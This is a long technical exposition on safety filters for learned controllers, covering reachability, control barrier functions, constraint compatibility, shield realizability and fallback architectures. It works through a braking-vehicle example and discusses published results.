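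Even with the right set, a filter can act too late. Many designs let the policy act freely while V is positive and switch to the avoidance controller at the boundary, where V = 0. A filter running in continuous time would detect the system reaching the boundary, but one that decides every half second can miss the crossing. At 45 m and 20 m/s, V is 5, so such a filter would allow full throttle. The next state is 34.6 m at 21.5 m/s, where V is −11.6 and the crash is unavoidable. The filter therefore has to evaluate V at the state the action leads to, not just at the current state.

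Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, measured how much this matters with a simulated robot that drove at a constant 0.3 m/s past four round obstacles and could only steer. The planner was designed to ignore the obstacles, and the filter had an exact model and perfect knowledge of the state. The robot updated its steering every 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, with 100 runs for each interval. The filter that switched at the boundary kept only 5 to 11 of the 100 runs safe at each interval.

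His remedy is to switch earlier, in any state from which the worst possible action could reach the doomed states before the next update. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86. Switching early is cruder than checking the proposed action. For the braking vehicle at 20 m/s, it would start full braking at any gap below 56.6 m, even if the policy proposed coasting from 50 m, which is admissible.

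According to the paper's formal result, the early switch guarantees safety under sampled control, yet 14 to 33 of every 100 runs failed. Borquez acknowledges in his discussion that the method gives no guarantee, and traces the failures to a value function computed for continuous time. The weak point in the proof is the claim that if the avoidance controller takes over while the robot is outside the doomed set, it can keep the robot outside. This holds if the controller can change its steering at any instant, but not necessarily if it must hold each choice for a tenth of a second. (The braking vehicle avoids this problem because its best action, full braking, stays the same until it stops.) Grid error may also have contributed, since the robot's median depth of entry into an obstacle in the failed runs with the early switch was between 6 and 16 mm, less than the 20 mm between grid points.

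### What exact computation costs, and how approximations fail

Borquez's robot has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. His grid had 101 × 281 × 181 points, about 5.1 million, which an ordinary computer handles easily. Three more variables with 100 points each would bring the total to 5.1 trillion.

This exponential growth is the main limit of the method. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) add in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that nearly all the computation happens before deployment, since looking up a stored value takes little time. But the stored values apply only to the surroundings for which the solver computed them. A robot in an unfamiliar building keeps meeting new obstacles, and Derajić (2026) in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* considers the computation too demanding to repeat for each new view.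 Designers therefore usually work with an approximation, such as the smaller set that a control barrier function typically certifies, or avoid computing the set by planning a backup manoeuvre at each step.

An approximation of the safe set can be too large or too small, and the consequences differ. Suppose the designer believes that the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² and uses the set d ≥ v²/12. This *outer* approximation contains the true safe set and also some states from which a collision is unavoidable. At 20 m/s it includes a gap of 33.4 m, from which even full braking leads to an impact at about 8 m/s, so checks at later steps cannot prevent the collision.

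Stopping the backward recursion early also produces an outer approximation of the safe set. The recursion starts with a small unsafe set and enlarges it, so every intermediate result counts some unsafe states as safe. A designer who runs out of computing time therefore can't rely on the result to guarantee safety.

An *inner* approximation contains only safe states but leaves some out. It must itself be controlled invariant. Suppose a designer adds a minimum gap of 25 m to the conditions for the true safe set, so that S contains the states with d ≥ v²/10 and d ≥ 25. At 25 m and 10 m/s, the vehicle is in S and could stop with 15 m to spare, but any action, including full braking, takes the gap below 25 m. The filter therefore finds no admissible action even though the state is safe, and the induction no longer guarantees safety at later steps.

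The designer can repair this by treating a gap below 25 m as the harm and running the recursion again. This gives the set d ≥ 25 + v²/10, which is controlled invariant. The earlier cautious rule, d ≥ v²/8, also gives a controlled invariant set, because the real brakes can always brake at least as hard as staying in the set requires.

Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems. Because V can never exceed the present margin ℓ, Derajić's networks learn only the non-negative amount to subtract from ℓ. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps an obstacle that the system has represented, however badly the network has learned. This excludes states already in collision, but not necessarily those from which a collision is unavoidable. For the vehicle, the amount to subtract is v²/10. A network that wrongly output zero would return the set d ≥ 0, which doesn't overlap the wall but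 includes states from which the vehicle can't avoid hitting it. One of Derajić's methods doesn't need the grid solver and handles systems with up to 13 state variables, and he calls its results barrier *candidates*. Yang and colleagues observe that learned approximations often lack formal guarantees, and that verifying the networks tends to reintroduce the scaling problem.

### Realizability

Researchers in formal logic ask the same question when they check whether a system can always satisfy a specification. A specification is *satisfiable* if some possible course of events satisfies it. It is *realizable* if the system can satisfy it whatever the environment does. "The gap to the lorry never falls below zero" is satisfiable, because the lorry might stay parked. If the lorry may reverse at any speed, the specification isn't realizable. Satisfiability only requires that some behaviour of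 the lorry and the vehicle together would work, but a real vehicle can't choose what the lorry does.

Kim and colleagues build their shields on this distinction. They define a *proper shield* as a function that takes the proposed action, the current observation and the shield's own memory and, for every observation and memory state, returns an action that satisfies the specification. Before deployment, an offline program checks whether such an action always exists, treating the observation and memory as controlled by the environment and the action as controlled by the system. If the check fails, the designer has to change the specification.

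This strict test would reject the rule "next gap above zero", because no action is admissible at 5.625 m and 12.5 m/s. It would also reject the correct rule for the vehicle if the check included states such as 5 m at 10 m/s, where it is too late for any action. If the check covers only states with d ≥ v²/10, it matches the definition of a controlled invariant set, and the correct rule passes. Kim and colleagues concede that their exhaustive check can be overly cautious, because it counts states that a shielded agent would never reach.

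The check also has to finish. The specifications are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next" and "always" to ordinary logic, and which is extended here with real numbers for positions and speeds. In the full language, a formula can refer to a variable's previous value and, through it, to values any number of steps back. This makes realizability undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every formula whether it is realizable.

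Kim and colleagues restrict themselves to what they call the anticipation fragment. A formula belongs to it if the current values and the chosen action determine the next values of the environment variables that matter to the formula. Such a formula can be written in terms of next values instead of previous ones. For the agent on a line, "the position equals the previous position plus the previous step" becomes "if x + a lies in a region, the next position lies in that region". In this fragment, the check always terminates with the right answer, but the relevant dynamics must be known and deterministic.

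Their main experiment uses a simulated robot that has to reach a target without a map. Besides the collision rules, a loop rule forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps, which is meant to keep it from going round in circles. The shield divides places and actions into grid cells to decide what counts as a repeat. In their model the robot turns and then moves a chosen distance, so standing still probably always satisfies the collision rules, but after a while the loop rule forbids it. If there are few action cells, each recent action also rules out a large share of the alternatives.

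To see whether ordinary testing would reveal the problem, Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes with each of several settings, without checking realizability first, and counted the episodes in which the shield found no action:

| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The setting with 100 steps and 30 cells passed all 500 episodes, but the offline check shows that it is unrealizable, meaning that at least one situation has no safe action. Five hundred episodes without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode, which is high for a robot that runs all day.

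With a realizable setting, they then measured what the shield does for safety. In training without a shield, success had reached 98.1% on average and collisions 1.2%, but collisions never settled at zero. The separate tests used five policies, with 100 runs for each of five random seeds. Each cell of the table gives the percentages of successes and collisions:

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | With loop rule | With closest safe action |
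|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Fully trained, B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Partly trained, A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Partly trained, B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| A without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The last policy is the most informative because it can't see obstacles and depends on the shield to avoid them. Collisions fell from 78% to zero under the collision rules, but success rose only to 40%, because in many runs the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule freed the robot in some of these runs, and choosing the safe action closest to the proposed turn freed it in more. The remaining 1% are the collisions attributed earlier to the robot's partial view. In a second simulation, four agents crossed a space they could fully observe. The shield reduced collisions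 from 35–49% to zero and raised success from 53–66% to at least 93%.

A failed check shows that something is wrong but not necessarily what. Kim and colleagues list the need to write requirements that are both reasonable and realizable as a key limitation. Some of them later worked on this problem in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that unrolls the formula over time steps to find a simple explanation of why no shield can satisfy it. For the faulty braking rule, a useful explanation would be the single state of 5.625 m at 12.5 m/s.

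### How the failure shows

A filter with the wrong set tends to intervene late and then have no admissible action left. Suppose the vehicle starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy always proposes coasting. The filter with the correct set intervenes after 1 second, at a gap of 40 m, and brakes fully for the remaining 4 seconds. The filter with the rule "next gap above zero" does not intervene until 2.5 seconds, when the gap is 10 m. It then replaces coasting with the closest admissible action, which is extremely light braking. At 3 seconds no admissible action remains, and the vehicle hits the wall at almost 20 m/s.

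In this run, the vehicle left the safe set when the filter let it coast on from 40 m. This was long before the filter's first intervention, which came only half a second before no allowed action remained. A tester can find the error in the log by simulating the best available manoeuvre, here full braking, from each recorded state. The filter passed the wrong action in the last state from which full braking still avoids the wall.

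The same simulation distinguishes the two kinds of faulty set. If the best manoeuvre fails from the state where the filter found no action, the filter has let the system into a state from which failure is unavoidable, either because its set is too large or because it checks the current state instead of the next one. If the manoeuvre succeeds, as it does at 25 m and 10 m/s under the minimum-gap rule, the state is safe but no action keeps the system inside the set, so the designer should make the set invariant before relying on it.

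## Checking that all constraints can be met together within the actuator limits

Working backwards from the unsafe states gave the safe set d ≥ v²/10, but this method often takes too much computation for a larger system. When it does, designers usually propose a function that describes a safe set and check whether the available actions can keep the system inside it. The check can fail because the actuators are too weak to meet one constraint on its own, or because two constraints each allow some actions but no action satisfies both.

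### Control barrier functions and their quadratic program

A control barrier function B(s) is non-negative on the chosen safe set and negative outside it. (Most papers call it h, which here already stands for the constraint on actions.) Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, define it for actions from a bounded set U. B qualifies if, in every state under consideration, some action in U satisfies

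Ḃ(s, a) + α(B(s)) ≥ 0.

Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes under action a, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(B) = κB with a positive gain κ. B can then fall quickly while it is large, only slowly near zero, and not at all at zero. In the earlier notation, the constraint on actions is h(s, a) = −Ḃ(s, a) − κB(s) ≤ 0.

For the braking vehicle, B = d − v²/10. The gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate a, so Ḃ = −v(1 + a/5), and the condition becomes

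a ≤ −5 + 5κB/v.

At 45 m and 20 m/s, B is 5, so κ = 1 gives a ≤ −3.75. The brakes can always satisfy this condition inside the safe set, because the right-hand side never drops below −5 while B ≥ 0.

The earlier check on the next state gave −2.42 for the same situation because it allows B to fall to zero within half a second. The barrier condition also assumes that the action can change at any instant. With κ = 10, it would allow full throttle at 45 m, and a vehicle that held full throttle for half a second could no longer stop in time. A filter that chooses an action only twice a second therefore still has to check the next state.

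The filter looks for the admissible action closest to the policy's proposal. With several barriers B₁, B₂ and so on, it solves

minimise (a − a_proposed)²

subject to Ḃᵢ(s, a) + κᵢBᵢ(s) ≥ 0 for every i, and −5 ≤ a ≤ 3.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and constraints that are linear in a. If the policy proposes coasting at 45 m and κ = 1, the program returns −3.75. The program has a solution exactly when at least one action satisfies both the constraints and the actuator limits.

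*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the solution to the safety filter's optimization program with any number of constraints. The formula helps in reinforcement learning, where training runs many simulations in parallel and solving the program at every step of each one takes too long. But the formula assumes a solution exists. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists feasibility under such filters among the field's open problems.

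### Why a limit on position doesn't restrict acceleration directly

Since the gap must never fall below zero, a simpler choice of barrier is B = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on a. The condition −v + κd ≥ 0 therefore constrains the current speed but not the acceleration. If v already exceeds κd, no acceleration can satisfy the condition at that instant.

Acceleration first appears in the second derivative of d, which is −a. Relative degree is the control theory term for the number of derivatives needed before the action appears. It is two for d, and one for d − v²/10 while the vehicle is moving.

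A higher-order barrier function handles this by turning the condition on speed into a barrier of its own. Let ψ = α₁d − v, with α₁ > 0. If ψ stays non-negative, the vehicle slows down as it approaches the wall and never passes it. Requiring ψ̇ + α₂ψ ≥ 0 then gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The vehicle must also start with ψ ≥ 0, so the safe set is smaller than d ≥ 0.

This construction doesn't ensure that the brakes are strong enough. With both gains equal to 1, the state at 20 m and 20 m/s has ψ = 0, and the rule requires a ≤ −20 m/s². Changing α₂ makes no difference there, because it multiplies ψ. The rule requires a ≤ −α₁v wherever ψ = 0, so brakes limited to 5 m/s² can satisfy it at speeds up to 20 m/s only if α₁ is at most 0.25. With α₁ = 0.25, the safe set is d ≥ 4v, which requires a gap of 80 m at 20 m/s, twice the stopping distance.

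### A barrier that the brakes cannot enforce

Suppose the designer believes that the brakes give 8 m/s² and writes B = d − v²/16. The condition becomes a ≤ −8 + 8κB/v, which requires a ≤ −8 on the boundary, where B = 0. The real brakes give only 5 m/s², so the admissible set is empty on the boundary, where the vehicle needs the filter.

The problem is not apparent farther from the boundary. Suppose κ = 1, the filter updates continuously, and the policy always proposes coasting at 20 m/s. The filter first intervenes 45 m from the wall, with gentle braking. About 0.3 seconds later, the vehicle can no longer stop in time, but the filter keeps finding admissible actions for almost another second. None remain once the vehicle is 23 m from the wall and moving at 16.4 m/s, when it needs 27 m to stop. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

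Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues define control barrier functions without limiting the size of the action, as do Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. The barrier d − v²/16 qualifies under this definition because a = −8 satisfies the condition. A theorem about control barrier functions therefore guarantees a real vehicle's safety only if the definition includes the vehicle's actuator limits.

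Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of an empty set of allowed actions. Infeasibility is *intrinsic* if the safe set is not controlled invariant. They prove that no function describing the same set can then be a valid barrier, for any α. The set d ≥ v²/16 is not controlled invariant, so tuning κ cannot help. Infeasibility is *representational* if the safe set is controlled invariant but the function or the gain is poorly chosen.

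Their example of a bad gain is a system with one state variable, ẋ = νx(1 − x²) + xu, whose safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. When ν = 4, the input u ranges from −1 to 1. Without input, x moves away from zero but slows to a stop at the ends of the interval, where the input can easily hold it. With B = 1 − x² and a gain of κ = 2, some allowed input satisfies the condition at every point in the set. With κ = 1, no allowed input satisfies it when |x| is between about 0.42 and 0.83, because x moves outwards faster than the condition allows, although this motion is harmless.

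It makes sense to test the boundary of the safe set before tuning anything. If some boundary state has no action within the actuator limits that keeps the system inside the set, the designer has to change the set or the actuators.

A larger value of B inside the safe set also doesn't necessarily mean that a state is farther from the boundary. Lin and colleagues prove that a designer can change a valid barrier's values at any finite number of interior states without changing the safe set. A training reward that grows with B may therefore favour states closer to the boundary.

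### Constraints that exclude each other

Suppose the vehicle now has a correct barrier, but a car towing a heavy trailer is following it closely at the same speed and can slow down by at most 2 m/s². To protect that car, the designer adds a second constraint, a ≥ −2, which limits the vehicle's own braking to the same rate.

At 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, the check on the next state allows only accelerations from −5 to −2.42 m/s². The rule for the following car allows only those from −2 to 3 m/s². Each constraint can be met alone, but no acceleration meets both.

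Both safe sets are controlled invariant, meaning that each state in a set has at least one action that keeps the vehicle in that set. From this state, full braking keeps the vehicle in the set where it can still stop before the wall, and coasting keeps it in the set where the following car is safe. The state belongs to both sets, but no single action keeps the vehicle in both. The intersection of two controlled invariant sets therefore need not be controlled invariant.

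It isn't enough to check that the constraints agree in the present state. At 60 m and 20 m/s, both rules allow a = −2. Suppose the vehicle brakes at that rate from the start, which is the most it can do for the wall without endangering the car:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Wall rule | Following-car rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | any a | a ≥ −2 |
| 0.5 | 50.25 | 19 | a ≤ 2.23 | a ≥ −2 |
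| 1.0 | 41 | 18 | a ≤ −0.21 | a ≥ −2 |
| 1.5 | 32.25 | 17 | a ≤ −2.94 | a ≥ −2 |

The conflict appears after 1.5 seconds, although the vehicle made no errors after the start. A vehicle limited to braking at 2 m/s² needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the joint safe set is d ≥ v²/4. At 20 m/s, this requires a distance of at least 100 m.

### Testing compatibility before use

For some systems, a designer can find all such conflicts in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose dynamics and safety limits are both linear. Each constraint then sets a lower or upper bound on the action along a fixed direction, and constraints that share a direction are grouped together. If the directions are independent and the actuators can move along each one separately, the filter has a solution exactly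 when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound in the same group, with the actuator limits counted among the bounds. The bounds depend linearly on the state, so a finite list of inequalities describes the *feasibility domain*, the set of states in which the filter has a solution.

A linear program can determine whether this domain contains the whole safe set by searching for a way to derive every inequality of the domain from those of the safe set. The same program can also choose each barrier's final gain, which multiplies the last term in its chain (α₂ in the example above).

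Their main example is an object on a line with position x, velocity w and an acceleration between −2 and 2. One of its five safety limits is x + w + 1 ≥ 0. At x = 2 and w = −2.8, the original design requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which exceeds the maximum. A higher gain would lower the requirement there. But at x = 2.5 and w = −3.5, the barrier x + w + 1 is zero, so the gain has no effect and the object needs an acceleration of at least 3.5. Mousavi and colleagues give a general test for conflicts like this, which no final gain can resolve. If the safe set is a bounded polytope, checking its corners is enough.

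They fix this by halving the lower-order gains of two position limits, which shrinks the safe set. For example, at x = 2.5 the object may approach the lower limit at a speed of at most 1.75 instead of 3.5. A common final gain then works if and only if it is at least 7/19, about 0.37, and they choose 0.4.

They also simulated an aircraft with two controls and limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. A filter that enforced only the limits on roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. Their filter kept all three within bounds, with a peak load of 0.00771 g. The simulation was nonlinear, but the certificates cover only the linear design model, so they do not prove that the filter will always keep the nonlinear model within these limits.

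For nonlinear systems, *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) divides the safe set into a grid of cells. At the centre of each cell, the method computes the largest margin by which one action can satisfy all the constraints. A negative margin proves that the constraints are incompatible at that state. A positive margin proves that they are compatible there and at nearby states, because the constraints change at a limited rate between states. The method divides any region not yet covered into smaller cells and repeats the check.

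Any answer the search gives is exact. The search is guaranteed to finish if the inputs are bounded and the constraints can be met together with some margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee an answer when the constraints can only just be met together, as with the braking barrier at its boundary, where full braking is just enough. Setting a minimum cell size ensures that the search stops, but the result may then be only an upper limit on the margin.

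In the paper's example, the state has to stay between two ellipses. With two inputs of up to 3 each, the method verified the pair of barriers in 169 seconds on a laptop. With inputs of up to 2, it found an incompatible state in 23 seconds. At that state, the outer ellipse alone needs the inputs to add 5.96 to its barrier's rate of change, but they can add at most 5.6. The failure therefore comes from weak actuators rather than a conflict between the ellipses, but the verdict "incompatible" doesn't distinguish the two. Even this two-dimensional problem took thousands of cells, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

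The paper's written definition of compatibility also contains a slip. Read literally, it requires only that each constraint can be satisfied by some action, even if the actions differ, so the wall rule and the following-car rule would count as compatible at 45 m. The paper's algorithm correctly looks for one action that satisfies all the constraints. A reader who implements the definition instead could approve a filter that has no solution.

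Specifications in temporal logic raise the same problem over several steps. The method of Rodríguez and colleagues, which unrolls a specification to explain why no shield can satisfy it, looks for moves by the environment that force a violation. In their smallest example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the shield chooses an integer y, under two rules:

- if x is below 2, the next y must exceed 1;
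- if x is at least 2, the present y must be below x.

The environment plays 1 and then 2. At the second step, y must be an integer greater than 1 and less than 2, and no such integer exists. A search limited to one step does not detect this conflict.

This explanation is *unconditional*, since the environment's moves work whatever the shield does. Others are *conditional* and depend on the shield's replies. In a second example, the environment plays 7. A negative reply obliges the next y to exceed 9, and any other reply obliges it to be at most 9. The environment then plays 10, which requires y below 10, or 18, which requires y above 18, whichever contradicts the obligation. (The paper's printed strategy switches at a reply of 5 instead of 0, so it fails for replies from 0 to 4.)

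Conditional explanations take longer to find. On a set of industrial specifications, the faster of two methods searched 100 steps for unconditional explanations in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Conditional searches over just 10 steps took 6 to 89 minutes.

For a drone in wind, one kind of explanation showed that the specification allowed turbulence too strong for any action to counter, and the other showed that it allowed wind that reversed from one step to the next. The designer can make the specification realizable by assuming that such wind won't occur, but the guarantee then no longer holds if it does.

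### Conflicts among several robots

Robots that share a space have a constraint for each pair that might collide, so conflicts between constraints become common. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compute a number, the feasibility reserve, that is non-negative exactly when the filter has a solution. They multiply each constraint by a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to 1, and add the results. If the sum is negative even for the best available action, no action can satisfy every constraint. The reserve is the lowest value, over all choices of weights, of the sum that the best available action gives.

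For the vehicle at 45 m, the constraints are −a − 2.42 ≥ 0 for the wall and a + 2 ≥ 0 for the following car. Averaging the two left-hand sides cancels a and gives −0.21, so no acceleration satisfies both constraints, and stronger brakes cannot help. With the barrier designed for brakes of 8 m/s², the only constraint on the boundary is −a − 8 ≥ 0. Full braking at 5 m/s² misses it by 3 m/s², but brakes that reached 8 m/s² would satisfy it.

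Sah and Keshavan write that this cancellation cannot occur under full actuation, when a robot can push in every direction, because every constraint then has an input that satisfies it. The vehicle is a counterexample, since it can both accelerate and brake, yet the cancellation still occurs. As with the faulty definition of compatibility, it isn't enough for each constraint to be satisfied by a separate action. Their theorem gives the correct test of whether some choice of weights makes the directions cancel. A designer who relied on their remark about full actuation might fit larger motors, which cannot resolve the conflict.

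The weights also show which constraints are responsible. The worst conflict can always be explained by at most as many constraints as there are inputs, plus one, so two are always enough for the vehicle. In 94% of 52 infeasible cases, relaxing the interaction that the method identified restored a solution.

When two robots share a constraint, the work of satisfying it has to be split between them. Sah and Keshavan choose the split that maximises the smallest margin of any robot. In 320 paired simulations, this reduced the share of control steps without a solution from roughly 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160 (15%). The margin describes a single instant and, as they note, doesn't imply that a solution will exist later.

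Conflicts between constraints can also warn of a safety violation. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a team breaks a safety limit only after some robot's constraints have become impossible to meet together. One assumption is that every new constraint is met with some margin when it becomes active. For such a team, a log of the steps at which a robot could not meet all its constraints shows where to look for the cause of a later violation.

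### What the designer can change

If a test finds a conflict, the designer can choose a *smaller safe set*. Enforcing d ≥ v²/4 protects both the vehicle and the car behind it, but limits the vehicle to 12.6 m/s when it is 40 m from the wall, instead of 20 m/s. The vehicle must also be inside the smaller set before the conflict arises. If the car pulls in behind when the vehicle is already 60 m from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, it is too late to meet both constraints. The designer must therefore either make the vehicle always keep the longer distance or assume that nobody will pull in.

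A *different gain* has smaller drawbacks but resolves fewer conflicts. Raising κ in the wall's barrier condition from 1 to 2.4 loosens the limit at 45 m from −3.75 to −2, which is just compatible with the following-car rule. At 40 m, however, B is zero, so the condition requires full braking whatever the gain. A higher gain also makes the filter intervene later and more sharply, which leaves less room for delay.

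The designer can instead build a *joint barrier function*, here B = d − v²/4. Its condition never requires braking harder than 2 m/s² inside the safe set, so it is always compatible with the following-car rule. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) offers a more general method that lets the designer construct a barrier for each requirement separately and then ensures that the combined set always has an admissible action. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues point out that simply merging existing barriers into one formula may shrink the safe set and still leave the quadratic program without a solution. Joint design takes more work, and the designer has to check the combination again whenever a requirement changes.

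The last option is to *rank the requirements* and give up the less important one when they conflict. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a drone whose two barriers can conflict only when its thrust lines up exactly with an obstacle, and the filter then has to relax one of them. The paper argues that these states form a set of measure zero that the drone can leave immediately. Near that alignment, though, turning has little effect on the obstacle constraint, so a drone with limited turning rates may face the conflict over a wider region.

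If the filter gives priority to avoiding the wall, the vehicle at 45 m has to brake harder than the car behind can, but it hits the wall at almost 15 m/s if the car behind has priority. Either ranking gives the filter an action to return, but the requirement it drops is no longer guaranteed, so someone has to decide in advance whose safety to leave without a guarantee.

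## Providing a fallback action that is safe when it is used

Ranking the requirements determines in advance which one to give up, but a filter still needs its fallback action when its solver runs out of time. For the braking vehicle, the fallback is full braking.

### Checking the fallback one step ahead

At 20 m/s, the vehicle can stop within 45 m if it brakes fully at once, but not if it first coasts for half a second. The fallback is therefore safe when the filter checks it but unsafe by the time the filter can next use it.

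The filter should therefore accept an action only if the fallback is safe from every state that the action may lead to. Suppose the policy proposes −3 m/s² instead:

d′ = 45 − 10 + 0.375 = 35.375 m

v′ = 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 m/s

Full braking from 18.5 m/s takes 18.5²/10 = 34.225 m, so the vehicle would stop 1.15 m before the wall. The filter accepts the proposal and stores the plan it checked, which is to accelerate at −3 m/s² for one step and then brake fully until the vehicle stops.

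At the next step, the policy proposes −3 m/s² again. This would leave the vehicle 26.5 m from the wall at 17 m/s, and it needs 28.9 m to stop from that speed. The filter therefore rejects the proposal and takes the next action from the stored plan, which is full braking. The vehicle is then 26.75 m from the wall at 16 m/s and needs 25.6 m to stop, so it would again stop 1.15 m before the wall.

### The Simplex architecture

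*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about twenty years earlier, long before engineers wanted to protect learned policies with it. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified (here, the learned policy);
- a baseline controller, simple enough for engineers to certify in advance;
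- a decision module, also certified, which determines whose output reaches the actuators.

Before deployment, the designer works out the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of safe states within which the baseline controller can keep the system indefinitely. If the baseline controller applies full braking, the recoverable set is d ≥ v²/10. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², the set shrinks to d ≥ v²/8, even though the brakes are capable of more.

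The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the system leaves this set. One common rule, similar to Borquez's early switch, shrinks the set by the farthest the state can move in one timestep and switches once the state is outside the smaller set. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to within one control period, and switches if that state is outside the set. It then keeps the baseline controller active for a minimum time, called the dwell time, because switching too quickly between two stable controllers can make the system unstable.

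The recoverable set is hard to compute for a complicated baseline controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of this set as the limiting factor in safe switching. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks that steer groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

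### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, applied the same idea to policies that train in a simulator and then control a real robot. The method assumes known, deterministic dynamics. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for a fixed time.
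3. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in a terminal set, where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely, the shield executes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

If the check succeeds, the backup policy works from the next state. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the backup policy along a run that the shield has already checked, so the backup policy still works one step later. By induction, the backup policy works at every step if it works from the first state.

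The designer never has to compute the recoverable set, because each simulation tests a single state. Bastani points out that the backup policy can even be trained with reinforcement learning.

### The predictive safety filter

The filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) introduced in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* has no fixed backup policy and searches for a new plan at each step. It chooses N actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1} such that

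- all predicted states and actions satisfy the constraints;
- the last predicted state, s_N, lies in a terminal set S_f;
- the first action, a₀, is as close as possible to the policy's proposal.

The filter executes a₀ and repeats the search at the next step.

For the vehicle, S_f can be the states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. One step at −3 slows the vehicle from 20 to 18.5 m/s, and stopping from there takes eight more steps, so the plan needs a horizon of at least N = 9. With N = 8, the only plan from 20 m/s is to brake fully at every step, even a kilometre from the wall, and with N = 7 no plan from that speed reaches S_f. A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. If S_f is the whole safe set d ≥ v²/10, then N = 1 is enough, and the search reduces to the earlier check on the next state.

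Recursive feasibility requires that if the filter has a plan now, it also has one at the next step. The proof assumes that the model is exact, that all states in S_f are safe, and that a terminal controller κ keeps the system in S_f with allowed actions. Suppose the filter has found this plan:

actions: a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1}

states: s₀, s₁, …, s_N, with s_N in S_f

The filter executes a₀, and the system arrives in s₁ because the model is exact. Now drop a₀ and add the terminal controller's action at the end:

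actions: a₁, …, a_{N−1}, κ(s_N)

states: s₁, …, s_N, s_{N+1}

The old plan satisfied the constraints up to s_N. The added action is allowed, and it leads to a state s_{N+1} that is still in S_f. The new plan therefore meets all the conditions, so the filter's search has a solution at the next step. By induction, if the search has a solution at the first step, it has one at every step.

For the vehicle, the shifted plan is eight steps of braking followed by one step at a standstill with a = 0. The filter will often find a plan closer to the policy's proposal, but if the solver misses its deadline, the filter can execute the shifted plan without solving anything.

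Wabersich and Zeilinger assume less about the terminal set. Their terminal controller must satisfy the constraints at every step after the system reaches S_f, but the system may leave S_f. This means s_{N+1} may lie outside S_f, so the last step of the proof above fails. Their algorithm therefore drops a₀ from the plan without adding a new action at the end. The remaining plan is valid for N − 1 steps, then for N − 2, and when no steps are left the terminal controller takes over. The system stays safe throughout, although the search over the full horizon may have no solution at some steps.

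Their simulated pendulum shows why the weaker assumption is useful. It had to swing up without passing 185 degrees on one side or −60 on the other. The terminal set contained angles within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller applied no torque. A lightly damped pendulum of ordinary length, released at 30 degrees, exceeds that speed at the bottom of its swing, so it leaves the set but stays well within the limits. The learning policy broke the limits without the filter, but with it, the policy swung the pendulum up after eight episodes (30 seconds of motion) without a violation.

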